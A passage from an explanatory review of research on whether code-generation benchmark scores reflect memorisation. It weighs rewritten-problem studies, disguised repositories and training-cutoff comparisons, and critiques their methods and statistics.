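The first two variants preserve the problem's meaning. The correct code is the same and the old tests still apply, so if the rewriting is good, a lower score should mean that the model relied on the familiar wording. The last two change the meaning, and a model may do worse on them simply because there is more to get right.

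A model can still pass a meaning-preserving variant with a memorised answer, as often happened in Opoku and Banahene's arithmetic experiment. Adding a constraint to the problem catches a model that repeats the old answer.

### New stories for old problems

Chen, Pusarla and Ray (2025), in *DyCodeEval*, automated the second kind of change. They treat a problem as an algorithm, which determines how hard it is, plus a context, which doesn't. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then replaces the context:

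1. Claude suggests real-world settings, such as fraud detection at a bank, until there are 50.
2. A program works out from the tests what type of data each input is, and Claude gives each input a role in one of the settings. There are 50 of these contexts per setting.
3. Claude rewrites the problem in one to three sentences to fit the context.
4. Claude answers two yes-or-no questions. Do the old and new descriptions mean the same thing? Does the original solution solve the new problem? If either answer is no, the process starts again.

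One HumanEval problem asks for the sum and the product of a list of numbers. One of the new versions keeps the algorithm but describes a disease-risk model that adds up a patient's health measurements and also multiplies them together. Nobody would have a reason to multiply these measurements, and the implausible story could itself be a distraction.

To check that the method detects memorisation, Chen and colleagues deliberately trained three small open models on benchmark problems. They report pass@3 for two of them. On the rewritten problems, each attempt is at a different version:

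| Model | Original problems | Rewritten problems |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22% | 17% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, trained on the benchmark | 82% | 13% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 31% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained on the benchmark | 88% | 24% |

The gap between scores on the original problems and on versions rewritten with new stories was 4 or 5 points before this training and 64 to 69 points after it. None of the gain on the original problems carried over to the rewritten ones, on which the models did slightly worse than before.

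Opoku and Banahene's models, by contrast, kept most of their gain on paraphrases, probably because a paraphrase leaves more of the original problem to recognise and a single number is easier to recall than a whole program. A new story is therefore a better test for crude memorisation than a light rewording. But a model may also have trained on several descriptions of the same task. *TRACER* (2026) matched HumanEval's bracket-checking problem to a differently worded version in a dataset for the later stages of training. A model trained on such data might do well on a reworded problem without working it out.

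Chen and colleagues tested 18 models. Among the models they had not contaminated, scores on the original and rewritten problems rose together, roughly in a straight line. The contaminated models were far from that line. All six ordinary models with published pass@3 scores did worse on the rewritten problems, by 4 to 11 points and by 7 on average.

One ordinary model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, was outside the 95% range around the line on both HumanEval and MBPP, and Chen and colleagues suspect that it was trained on both. Among about a dozen ordinary models, one outlier on a single benchmark would be unremarkable, but the same model being an outlier on both is more suspicious. Training on similar exercises could produce the same pattern, though.

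### Small changes to code that a model has to read

In *RE-IMAGINE*, Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) looked for memorisation in a different task, predicting a program's output without running the code. They used CRUXEval, a public set of 800 short Python functions, and gave the model a function and an input for each problem.

The researchers made small changes to the functions, such as shifting a number by up to 10, replacing a string with random characters of the same length, swapping the two branches of an if-statement, or turning an operator into its opposite. They then ran each new function to get the correct answer. The changes alter the answer, so a model that recites the old one will be wrong, but they keep the code's length and running time about the same.

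Accuracy fell. Xu and colleagues consider this a particularly strong sign of memorisation, because the changes should barely affect difficulty.

But several of the changes also make the code odder. Reversing a familiar word is easier for a model than reversing random characters, and swapping two branches can leave a function that no programmer would write on purpose. Making the same changes to functions that no model had seen would show how much of the drop in scores comes from the oddness alone.

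Xu and colleagues' other code test suggests that distraction, rather than memorisation, could explain a good deal of the drop in scores on altered problems. In the Loop benchmark, the model reads a short C program and finds a condition that stays true each time a loop repeats. The researchers added irrelevant variables that left the original answer correct, so a model that had memorised it could have repeated it and passed. Yet scores fell, and they fell further when the extra variables had ordinary names instead of names like `junk_0`. The models were easily distracted, which is a weakness in reading code but is different from relying on memorised answers.

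Unfamiliar coding style can also lower scores, even when the problem stays the same. In *ReMind*, Gao, Peng and Ren (2025) had five models write correct solutions to 152 HumanEval problems and then predict the outputs of their own and each other's code. DeepSeek-V3 was right about its own code 85.5% of the time, but about the other models' code only 49% to 55% of the time. Its accuracy on their code rose by 4 to 8 points when it first rewrote that code in its own way. On newer contest problems, its advantage with its own code was only 6 to 12 points, so familiarity with HumanEval may have contributed to the larger gap there.

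### Harder versions of HumanEval

EvoEval has 828 problems, all of them GPT-4's rewrites of HumanEval. Xia and colleagues tested 51 models on them in 2024. The average drops here are relative:

| Type of change | What is different | Average drop | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (HumanEval) | | | 82.3% |
| Tool use | A new problem, with helper functions supplied | 4.9% | 68% |
| Subtle | One requirement | 5.0% | 76% |
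| Creative | An unusual story and a new task | 50.2% | 66% |
| Difficult | Extra or less common requirements | 58.7% | 52% |
| Combine | Ideas from two problems | 78.1% | 53% |

The overall average drop is 39.4%, but the figure for subtle changes is misleadingly low because GPT-4 made those variants from 100 problems that were easier than the rest of HumanEval. Measured against those 100 problems alone, the average drop for subtle changes was 24.0%.

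Xia and colleagues also report that individual models' scores fell by between 19.6% and 47.7%. Those figures include the original HumanEval score as one of the six scores in each model's average. Without it, the drops range from about 23% (GPT-4) to 57% (a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model). In percentage points, the two models lost similar amounts, with GPT-4 going from 82% to 63% and Mistral from 28% to 12%. Whether weaker models fall further therefore depends largely on whether the drop is measured in percentage points or relative to the original score.

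Another 328 problems in EvoEval differ from the originals only in having longer or shorter wording. On these, instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, lost 3% to 4% of their scores, while base models, which have learned only to continue text, gained 1% to 2%.

Drops are therefore much smaller on variants that preserve the problem's meaning. They were at most about 4% on average for rewording and 11% to 23% for the new stories in *DyCodeEval*, compared with 59% for extra requirements and 78% for combined problems. The studies used different models, but the drops grow with the amount of new work, as one would expect if difficulty caused most of them. GPT-4 also still solved 76% of the subtly changed problems, where the old solution looks right but is wrong. A model that mainly recited old solutions should have done very badly on them.

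### Changes in rank

GPT-4-Turbo had the highest HumanEval score, but GPT-4 beat it by 2 points on the difficult problems, 5 on the creative ones and 8 on the combined ones. With 100 problems of each type, chance could explain any of these leads.

Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference between WizardCoder-1.1 and Phind-CodeLlama-2. They scored 74% and 71% on HumanEval, but 48% and 22% on the difficult problems. Xia and colleagues point out that WizardCoder was trained on exercises that a model had created by making simpler ones harder, which is also how GPT-4 produced the difficult problems. A good score on such variants may therefore reflect training on similar ones.

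### Combining and splitting problems

The combined problems in EvoEval often need logic that neither original contains. To avoid this, Xia and colleagues joined pairs of problems so that the output of one became the input of the other. For example, a function might add two numbers and then multiply the odd digits of the result. GPT-4 solved 75% of the joined problems whose two parts it could solve separately.

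Claude 3 scored only 45%, while a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters scored 62%. Claude 3 scored much higher than the DeepSeek model on the other tests, so this one probably measures something besides the ability to combine ideas, such as how a model interprets two descriptions joined together.

Xia and colleagues also split 50 HumanEval problems into two simpler problems each. GPT-4 had solved 47 of the originals, but it solved both halves of only 37 of those. Extra difficulty seems unlikely to explain the drop, and the researchers suggest that models may be recovering solutions from their training data.

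The selection of the original problems could also explain the gap. The researchers chose 47 problems that GPT-4 had already solved, so its success rate on them was necessarily 100%, and almost any new set would look worse by comparison. GPT-4 solved 84 of the 94 halves, or 89%, which is above its overall HumanEval score.

### Problems that reuse the model's own solution

*HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) pairs a familiar problem with a harder one that builds on it. For instance, after writing `vowels_count`, a model might have to find the word with the most vowels in each of several sentences.

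| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval Pro | HumanEval Pro with one worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 97.6% | 76.2% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 75.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.1% | 72.6% | 79.9% |

(The paper's text gives o1-mini's HumanEval score as 96.2%.) Yu and colleagues describe the typical drop as 10 to 15 points, but on HumanEval, 15 of the 17 tuned models lost between 15 and 26 points.

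Some loss is inevitable when a task has two steps. If a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each step right, it will get both right 81% of the time. Errors in the first function can also matter more when a second function relies on it. The stronger tests in HumanEval+ had already lowered o1-mini's score to 90.2%.

The worked example removed 40% of o1-mini's drop on HumanEval Pro and half of its drop on MBPP Pro, even though it mainly shows what a complete answer looks like and can't teach a model much about programming. Many failed programs used a function or variable that they never defined, which can happen when a model calls its first function but leaves out its definition. A good part of the drop therefore came from an unfamiliar format.

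### Whether tuned models fall further

Yu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning brings only marginal improvements on these two-step problems. Their results include seven pairs of base and tuned models, whose average scores are:

| Benchmark | Base models | Tuned models | Gain from tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 56.7% | 82.7% | 26 points |
| HumanEval Pro | 45.7% | 57.2% | 11 points |
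| MBPP | 76.0% | 79.8% | 4 points |
| MBPP Pro | 57.1% | 60.1% | 3 points |

Less than half of the HumanEval gain from tuning carried over to HumanEval Pro, although that was still a sizable 11 points. The gain on MBPP was much smaller, but most of it carried over. The tuning data may have included many exercises that resembled HumanEval in particular, or tuning may have helped the models with HumanEval's format.

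A tuned model's score can fall further even if the model hasn't seen the test problems. In *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed one piece of logic in each task from MBPP+ and from BigCodeBench, a harder set of Python tasks. Four programmers judged 91% of the MBPP+ rewrites and 79% of the BigCodeBench rewrites to be about as hard as the originals. The rest were split almost evenly between harder and easier.

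The researchers then multiplied each model's relative drop by the similarity, from 0 to 1, between its new answers and the old solutions. If a model falls from 80% to 60%, a relative drop of 0.25, and the similarity is 0.7, the index is 0.25 × 0.7, or 0.175. A high value means the model does worse on the changed tasks while still writing code that looks like the old solutions.

Zhang and colleagues trained models to imitate reference solutions for four fifths of BigCodeBench. Both accuracy and the index rose on the remaining fifth, which was left out of this training. The models had become better at a familiar kind of task, but also more likely to give the usual answer when the task called for something else. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that a high index doesn't show that a task was in the training data. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded working code, raised the index less.

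Larger models adapted better to the simpler tasks. On MBPP+, the index fell from 0.072 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to zero for the largest, so the largest lost no accuracy. The index remained substantial on BigCodeBench.

More recent evidence also points to limited memorisation on simple exercises. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) measured how sensitive code models are to small changes in their prompts, and found that most generalised well on basic code generation. The main exception was StarCoder on APPS, a set of contest-style problems. Sensitivity was higher for writing tests than for writing functions. The paper attributes this to the greater complexity of writing tests, so high sensitivity doesn't prove memorisation. StarCoder, CodeLlama and the Qwen2.5 models are all much weaker than today's leading models, and the large drops of 2024 are a poor guide to how much the leading models'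 scores would fall.

### Errors in generated variants

Language models wrote most of these variants, and their first drafts contained many mistakes. When Yu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V2.5's reference solutions for HumanEval Pro, only 64.0% worked. People repaired the rest over two rounds. The expected outputs in the tests come from running the reference solution, so a solution that runs but does the wrong thing will still pass its own tests, and only a careful reader will notice the error.

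A manual check in *DyCodeEval* found that 95% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rewrites were consistent with the original problem, compared with 83% for the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even a 5% error rate matters when scores drop only slightly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score fell from 72% to 64% on the rewritten problems. If it failed every faulty variant, those alone would account for nearly 4 of the 8 points. Chen and colleagues also told Claude to leave out examples of inputs and outputs, which HumanEval problems normally include. Unless the researchers put them back, the rewritten problems gave models less information.

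HumanEval's own reference solutions had defects too, but a comparison between old and new problems is distorted if the new ones have more errors.

The choice of which model writes the problems may also favour some models. For EvoEval, GPT-4 solved each new problem twice and revised the description until its two solutions agreed. Xia and colleagues then checked every problem by hand, but the process still favours descriptions that GPT-4 understands, and GPT-4 had the smallest relative drop of all 51 models. On HumanEval Pro, DeepSeekCoder-V2, a close relative of the model that wrote the problems, had the highest score and the smallest drop among tuned models. Both were strong models anyway, so these results are a reason to suspect an advantage but don't establish one.

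### What would make a variant fair

A fair meaning-preserving variant would give the model the same information as the original, including any examples, and use the same tests. Someone other than the model that wrote the variant would check that the old solution is still correct and that the new description has only one reasonable reading. A meaning-changing variant would also need evidence that it is no harder than the original. Zhang and colleagues' blind ratings are a good start, although they measure only difficulty for people.

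Even careful rewriting may make a problem slightly harder, so the test needs a control. Researchers could use the same method to rewrite problems that the model can't have seen. Suppose rewriting lowers a model's score by 10 points on HumanEval and by 7 on the unseen problems. Rewriting itself would then account for about 7 of the 10 points, and the other 3 could come from familiarity with HumanEval.

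*Beyond Retrieval* (2026), a code-search benchmark, already provides material for such a control: it rewrites the descriptions of recent contest problems while keeping the algorithms. Running the same models on the original and rewritten versions of both sets would show whether rewriting lowers scores more on old, public problems than on new ones.

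## Existing codebases rewritten without changing their behaviour

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* applies this kind of control to whole software projects, rewriting the codebases in SWE-bench Verified so that agents face the same bugs in unfamiliar code. It does the same to a set of newer tasks. The programs still behave as before, so the original tests can grade the answers.

The researchers first tested what models could recall, following OpenAI's memory probe. Experts split each issue into pieces and revealed them one at a time, from the most general to the most specific. The model saw the task's ID but no code, tests or gold patch. After each piece, the experts checked whether the model had mentioned specific details they hadn't revealed, such as the affected file, the logic of the repair or lines of the patch.

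Every model showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled details of the patch or tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure is hard to interpret without a similar test on new issues, because the models Liang and colleagues tested could often name the right file for new issues too. General knowledge is less likely to explain the 18%, although a short fix can be easy to guess once most of the issue is visible.

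### Four kinds of disguise

The researchers' software, SchrodingerRepo, can make four changes, separately or together:

1. **Rewording the issue.** One AI model rewrites the text, another checks that no requirement has gone missing, and an engineer reviews the result.
2. **Renaming.** The software splits the project's own names for files, classes and functions into words, and swaps each word for another one throughout. Django's `QuerySet`, which represents a database query and its results, becomes `LedgerSuite`. Names from Python itself and from outside libraries stay the same.
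3. **Reordering.** The functions and classes in a file appear in a new random order, except where one has to come before another.
4. **Rewriting.** An AI agent rewrites the code around the bug in a different form, without fixing the bug.

Renaming changes only what the agent sees. The software translates the issue, the code and the output of every command into the new names, and translates the agent's commands back before running them. The agent can therefore still search the code for a name that appears in the issue. Reordering and rewriting change the real files, but only the files the gold patch touches.

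After reordering or rewriting a project, the researchers ran its tests and required that those that had passed before still pass and that the tests for the bug still fail. For each kind of change, reviewers also compared 100 changed tasks with the originals and confirmed that both versions described the same problem and gave the same information.

These checks show that the bug is still there, but not that fixing it is enough to pass the tests. If the rewriting agent added a second fault in code that only the failing tests run, a correct repair of the original bug would still fail. Repairing the rewritten code by hand and rerunning the tests would reveal such faults. They can't have been very common, because rewriting on its own lowered scores by less than 3 points.

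### How much the disguise lowered scores

The agents all used mini-SWE-agent, and most results are averages over three differently disguised versions of each task:

| Model | Original projects | All four changes | Fall in points | Fall from renaming alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
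| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 | not tested |

Gemini was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage, so its larger drop in score isn't comparable with the other models' drops. Testing it on the other 200 tasks would have shown whether its score dropped less where the evidence of leakage was weaker.

Renaming had the largest effect on every model tested on each change separately. Rewording the issue did not change either GPT model's score and lowered DeepSeek's by 2 points. Reordering lowered scores by 0.8 to 3.4 points, and rewriting lowered them by 1.2 to 2.8 points.

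Agents also took more actions on the rewritten codebases. DeepSeek's average rose from 46 actions per task to 100, and GPT-5.4-mini's from 11 to 20. For both models, over 80% of the extra actions were exploration, which includes moving around the project, searching, reading files and running small experiments. The rest were editing and testing.

In one Django task, the agent had to fix a bug that overwrote methods programmers had written themselves. Django was replacing them with its automatically created `get_FOO_display` methods, where `FOO` is a field name. In the original project, the agent searched for that name pattern, found the right file immediately and finished after 37 actions. In the disguised project, where the pattern was `render_FOO_label`, the agent listed files, searched the source code and tests, and built a small example to confirm what the method did. It submitted the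 same patch after 217 actions.

### The control on newer tasks

To control for difficulty, the researchers took 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding recent issues. The model scored 17.27% on them before and after all four changes. The researchers conclude that the changes remove familiar cues and don't make the tasks harder to solve.

That conclusion rests on only 19 solved tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini solved 24% fewer tasks when the code was disguised. The same proportional loss on the new tasks would have taken it from 19 solved tasks to 14 or 15, a fall of about 4 points. The margin of error on the difference between its two scores on the new tasks is about 10 points if the scores are treated as independent. A task-by-task comparison would be more precise, but the margin would still be over 4 points if just three tasks had gone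 from solved to failed and three others from failed to solved.

The control rules out some serious problems. For example, if the translation software often broke the agent's commands, the score on the new tasks would probably have fallen too.

The number of actions is more informative than the unchanged score. With the disguise, GPT-5.4-mini took 76% more actions on SWE-bench Verified, but only 8% more on the new tasks. If the disguise made every project harder to search, one would expect a larger increase on the new tasks. The researchers also saw larger increases in older, widely used projects, which a model is more likely to know. However, the model failed 83% of the new tasks, and a failing agent may give up after about the same number of actions whatever the names are. Older projects also tend to be larger, so they take longer to search without familiar names.

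### New names may also be worse names

`LedgerSuite` is less familiar than `QuerySet`, but also less informative. Someone who had never used Django could guess that a `QuerySet` relates to queries, whereas `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting. Some replacements are reasonable, such as `storage_engine` for Django's `db` folder, but others lose information, such as `anchor.py` for `base.py`. A drop in scores after renaming could therefore come from worse names, even if the model had never seen the project.

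Changing the names in a piece of code can make models worse at understanding it. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in short pieces of code with placeholders such as `var0`, and then with names from unrelated code. Models generally did worse with placeholders and worse still with misleading names, and their answers often followed the meaning of the misleading names. The effect was smaller when the surrounding code was enough to work out the answer. *When Names Disappear* (2025) reports that removing names also made models worse at predicting what a program does when it runs, although the names don't affect the result. Shen and colleagues tested older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, so the effect may be smaller in newer ones.

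Good names help human programmers too, so a model that uses them isn't cheating. To test whether a model benefits from the information in the names or from having seen them before, researchers could replace the names in a project with others that programmers new to it find just as helpful. If scores still fell, familiarity with the original names would be the more likely cause.

### Longer searches

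In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made SWE-bench Verified projects harder to search without changing how they behave. They routed imports, the lines that load code from other files, through chains of four extra files. They also renamed the file that needed fixing, put similar-looking decoys near it, and moved fixed values into separate data files. The average score of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files they opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell by 12 points and GPT-4.1's by 20.

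Li and colleagues also found that GPT-5 opened only one file in 54% of the original tasks it solved. An agent can do this if it remembers the project or if the issue and file names make it obvious where to look. SchrodingerRepo's renaming may remove both advantages.

SchrodingerRepo stops every attempt after 250 actions, so an attempt can fail because the search takes longer. The agent in the Django example came close to that limit. In the disguised projects, DeepSeek averaged 100 actions and Gemini 92, so some of their attempts may well have run out, but SchrodingerRepo doesn't report how many did. The limit can't be the main explanation for the results as a whole, because it probably matters little for the two GPT models, which averaged 20 and 33 actions, and both lost more points than DeepSeek.

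The GPT models may have lost so much because they did little work on each task. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), an independent leaderboard that also uses mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.4-mini scored 73.0% and GPT-5.1 scored 69.8%, both about 25 points higher than in the SchrodingerRepo experiment. GPT-5.4-mini used about 1.76 million tokens per task there, compared with about 67,000 in the experiment, so the two groups probably ran the models with different settings. An agent that stops after eleven actions has to find the right code quickly, and the same models might lose less if they worked for longer. The SchrodingerRepo experiment also included no model close to the leaderboard's top score of 97.0%, set by Claude Opus 5.

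### Smaller changes with many repeated runs

In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) made smaller changes and measured their effect more carefully. They chose 54 tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve, 28 from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-Bench Pro. For each task, they ran every agent 20 times on the original project and once on each of 20 altered versions. The alterations included swapping the two branches of an if-statement, adding code that never runs, and planting an unused method whose name came from the issue.

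Four models in two scaffolds on two benchmarks gave 16 combinations. Scores fell in 13 of them, by up to 6.7 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation for six of the falls. The average fall was larger on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified:

| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 1.25 points | 1.88 points |
| OpenCode | 1.65 points | 3.65 points |

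If familiarity were the main cause, SWE-bench Verified should show the larger falls, because OpenAI found that models recalled its tasks more often and in more detail. It did not, but this evidence against familiarity is limited, since three tasks account for about two thirds of the 6.7-point fall and a different selection of tasks could reverse the order. In addition, Mahmud and colleagues renamed only local variables, so agents could still recognise the project's files, classes and functions.

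Some failures in the agents' logs have nothing to do with memory. In one task, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for a word from the issue and was misled by unused text that contained it. In another, a MiniMax model found in the project's history that the latest change had altered the code, and reversed that change before making its own repair.

### Larger drops on more familiar code

A larger drop in scores on code that is more familiar to the model, which medical researchers would call a dose-response relation, is better evidence of memorisation than an average drop. Odd-looking code or mistakes in the rewriting could lower scores on any project, but they wouldn't by themselves explain why scores fall more on familiar code.

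In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in Defects4J, the set of older Java bugs. They gave seven models the faulty function, a failing test and its error message. They then repeated this with functions they had rewritten by replacing names with suitable synonyms, turning for-loops into while-loops, reversing if-statements or making similar changes. Each model had ten attempts at each version of a bug.

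They measured familiarity by how well a model could predict the original file. For each token, the model gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the score is the average of −log p. A model that gives every token a probability of 0.9 has a score of 0.11, while one that gives every token 0.5 has a score of 0.69. Low scores mean that the text is familiar, or at least predictable. The calculation needs access to the model's probabilities, so the researchers could do it only for four open models:

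| Model | Bugs it could solve | Fall in success rate | Correlation between familiarity and fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 179 | 16.0 points | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 201 | 8.3 points | 0.30 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 36 | 7.8 points | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 110 | 6.9 points | 0.22 |

Among the three closed models, scores fell by 4.0 points for GPT-4o, 4.9 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5.8 for GPT-4o-mini. All four open models had their largest drops on the 20% of bugs whose code was most familiar to them.

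This is evidence of memorisation, but the relation is weaker than it first appears. The correlations cover only the more familiar half of the bugs, and StarCoder2's could be due to chance. For three of the four models, the drop grew again on the least familiar code. De Koning and colleagues suggest that models have low confidence on such code, so small changes easily cause errors.

Differences in bug difficulty could produce the same pattern without any memorisation. A success rate of 10% can fall by at most 10 points, so easier bugs leave more room for a drop. If familiar code tends to contain easier bugs, it will show larger drops. Comparing familiar and unfamiliar bugs that a model originally solved equally often would remove this problem.

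Some of the drops are exaggerated because the results include only bugs that a model had solved at least once in ten attempts at the original version. If a model has a 7.5% chance of solving each bug, the bugs it solves at least once will show an average success rate of about 13.9% in those ten attempts. In a second set of attempts, the rate will return to about 7.5%, even if the code hasn't changed. StarCoder2 fell from 13.9% to 6.1%, so this selection could explain most of its drop. The effect is much smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved its selected bugs 77% of the time, and could explain only a small part of Llama's 16-point drop.

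Other findings about Defects4J are mixed. Llama 3.1 had the largest drop, although *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* had found little sign that it was especially familiar with Defects4J. *Learned or Memorized?* found that small changes to Defects4J problems affected models surprisingly little, which is hard to reconcile with heavy memorisation.

De Koning and colleagues also tested the closed models on GitBug-Java, a set of bugs from 2023. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did slightly better on the rewritten versions, while GPT-4o-mini fell by 8.7 points. These results cover only 37, 17 and 15 solvable bugs. The models' training data ran until about October or November 2023, so the models could have seen many of the fixes.

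De Koning and colleagues found that renaming alone rarely had a clear effect. The change most consistently linked to lower scores was turning a chain of else-if conditions into nested if-statements. Their renaming used synonyms that suited the context, and they gave the model the faulty function so that it didn't have to search. Their renaming result therefore fits the idea that SchrodingerRepo's renaming lowers scores partly because it makes names less informative or code harder to find.

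### Old tests with new inputs

*RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the projects' code unchanged but changes the inputs to their tests, so a memorised answer no longer works. The model reads a test with the expected result hidden, along with other files from the project, and has to work out the result. One test creates a map of surface temperatures with 90 latitudes and 180 longitudes, and the model has to predict the shape of the stored data, `(90, 180, 1)`.

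When the researchers supplied exactly the files that each test uses, all seven models scored 3.0 to 8.8 points lower on the new inputs. DeepSeek-R1, the best model, fell from 69.1% to 65.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on memorisation.

The rewriting tool was meant to design more complex tests and to cover unusual cases, so the new questions were probably harder. In one example, the original test used valid settings, while the new one included an invalid setting that the model had to detect.

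A second experiment also suggests that scores dropped because the new tests are harder. The researchers chose files with a keyword search instead of supplying the right ones, and the search often missed something the model needed. The average drop between the old and new tests shrank from 5.4 points to 1.2. A model that had memorised the old answers could still give them without the right files, so its advantage on the old tests should have remained. If the new tests were just harder, the drop would shrink, because without the right files a model often can't work out even the easier answers.

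## Problems published after a model was trained

A model may do worse on a rewritten problem because the rewriting made it harder. New problems avoid this complication. Programming contests publish them every week, and open-source projects fix new bugs every day, so researchers can split problems of one kind at a model's cutoff, the date when its training data ends. The model may have seen the earlier problems and their solutions, but it shouldn't have seen the later ones. This is a natural experiment, because the researchers don't control which problems fall on each side of the cutoff.

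A model could score lower on problems published after its training cutoff because those problems are harder. Comparing models with different cutoffs helps test this explanation. If problems became harder in autumn 2023, for example, every model should do worse from then on. If each model's score falls at its own cutoff instead, the more likely cause is that earlier problems were in its training data.

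### Codeforces and Project Euler

In March 2023 the programmer Horace He tried GPT-4 on some of the easiest problems from the contest site Codeforces. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. Chance would almost never produce such a split, but with so few problems the two groups could easily have differed in ways other than date.

*To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, by Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, systematically compared how GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo performed on problems published before and after the models' September 2021 training cutoff. The researchers used Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and problems from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. They counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub, as a rough measure of how often the problem could have appeared in the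 models' training data. They checked whether this count predicted success on problems from before and after the cutoff, controlling for difficulty rating.

For problems published before the training cutoff, the number of times a problem was mentioned predicted GPT-4's success. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of that number was associated with 4.5% higher odds of passing a Codeforces test and 47.8% higher odds of answering a Project Euler problem correctly. That would lift a 50% chance of success to about 51% on Codeforces and about 60% on Project Euler. For Codeforces problems published after the cutoff, the number of mentions no longer predicted success. If frequently mentioned problems were simply easier, the link should have remained.

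The evidence is weaker for the other models, because the link clearly differed between the two periods only for GPT-4. Newer problems have also had less time to collect mentions on GitHub, which makes a link harder to detect. Models were no better at recalling the titles of problems with many mentions than those with few, though they should have been if the count were a good measure of exposure.

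None of the models solved any of the 73 Project Euler problems published after the cutoff. Roberts and colleagues asked for the final number rather than a program, so the result is little evidence about the models' programming ability. Recent Project Euler problems need long calculations, which a 2023 model could hardly do in its answer. The model could give the right number only by remembering it. The failures are good evidence that many of the earlier successes came from memory, but GPT-4 might still have been able to write programs for some of the 73.

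### Scores that fell at the cutoff

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) turned this method into a benchmark that keeps growing. Its software collects problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records the date of each contest. The version in the paper has 612 problems from May 2023 to August 2024, with more than 18 tests per problem on average. Evaluators test a new model only on problems published after its training cutoff, or after its release if the developer hasn't disclosed a cutoff.

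Several models did much worse on LeetCode problems published after a date that matched the model's training cutoff or release. The date was August 2023 for DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter coding model (just before its release), October or November 2023 for GPT-4o, January 2024 for Mistral's Codestral, and April 2024 for a Claude model. Codestral's score fell from 36.5% to 28.3%. The base version of the DeepSeek model fell from about 60% on problems from May 2023 to about zero on those from September.

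Other models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large, showed no significant change over the same months. (The paper uses the label "Claude-3S" in both groups. The model whose score fell is probably Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had an April 2024 cutoff, and the steady one is probably Claude 3 Sonnet.) GPT-4 Turbo is an especially useful comparison because the first version had training data only up to April 2023, so every problem was new to it. Such comparison models are hard to find for older benchmarks. Its steady score suggests that the LeetCode problems did not become much harder.

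Scores fell mainly on LeetCode problems. On AtCoder problems, all the models' scores were fairly stable. People often practise LeetCode problems for job interviews and post their solutions, so the models were probably more likely to have seen them. DeepSeek's developers had noticed higher scores on LeetCode contests from July and August 2023 and acknowledged that contamination was possible.

These comparisons can detect only large effects. A two-month window contains about 40 LeetCode problems, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. A model that gained 5 points from seeing problems during training would look the same as one that gained nothing.

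### Strong on HumanEval but weak on contest problems

Jain and colleagues also compared models' scores on HumanEval+, the version of HumanEval with more tests, and LiveCodeBench's easy contest problems. Base models and closed models from companies such as OpenAI did about equally well on both. Many open models tuned to follow instructions did much worse on the contest problems. DeepSeek's smallest tuned model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 60% on HumanEval+ and 26% on the easy contest problems. It beat Command R+, a model nearly 100 times its size, on HumanEval+ but scored far below it on the contest problems.

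The gap probably arose because the tuned models were trained on many exercises that resembled HumanEval, which would give them a real but narrow skill. The split by date can't explain it, since the comparison used only problems from September 2023 onwards. A simple difference in difficulty also seems unlikely, because the base models performed about equally well on both sets. The results on HumanEval Pro support the narrow-skill explanation.

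The set-up may exaggerate the gap, because the researchers gave a worked example to base models but not to tuned ones. A worked example had helped o1-mini a good deal on HumanEval Pro, so some of the tuned open models may have struggled with the format of contest problems. But the closed models did well without an example, so the format can't have been a serious obstacle in general. Tuning also raised the scores of three larger open models on contest problems by 7 to 10 points.

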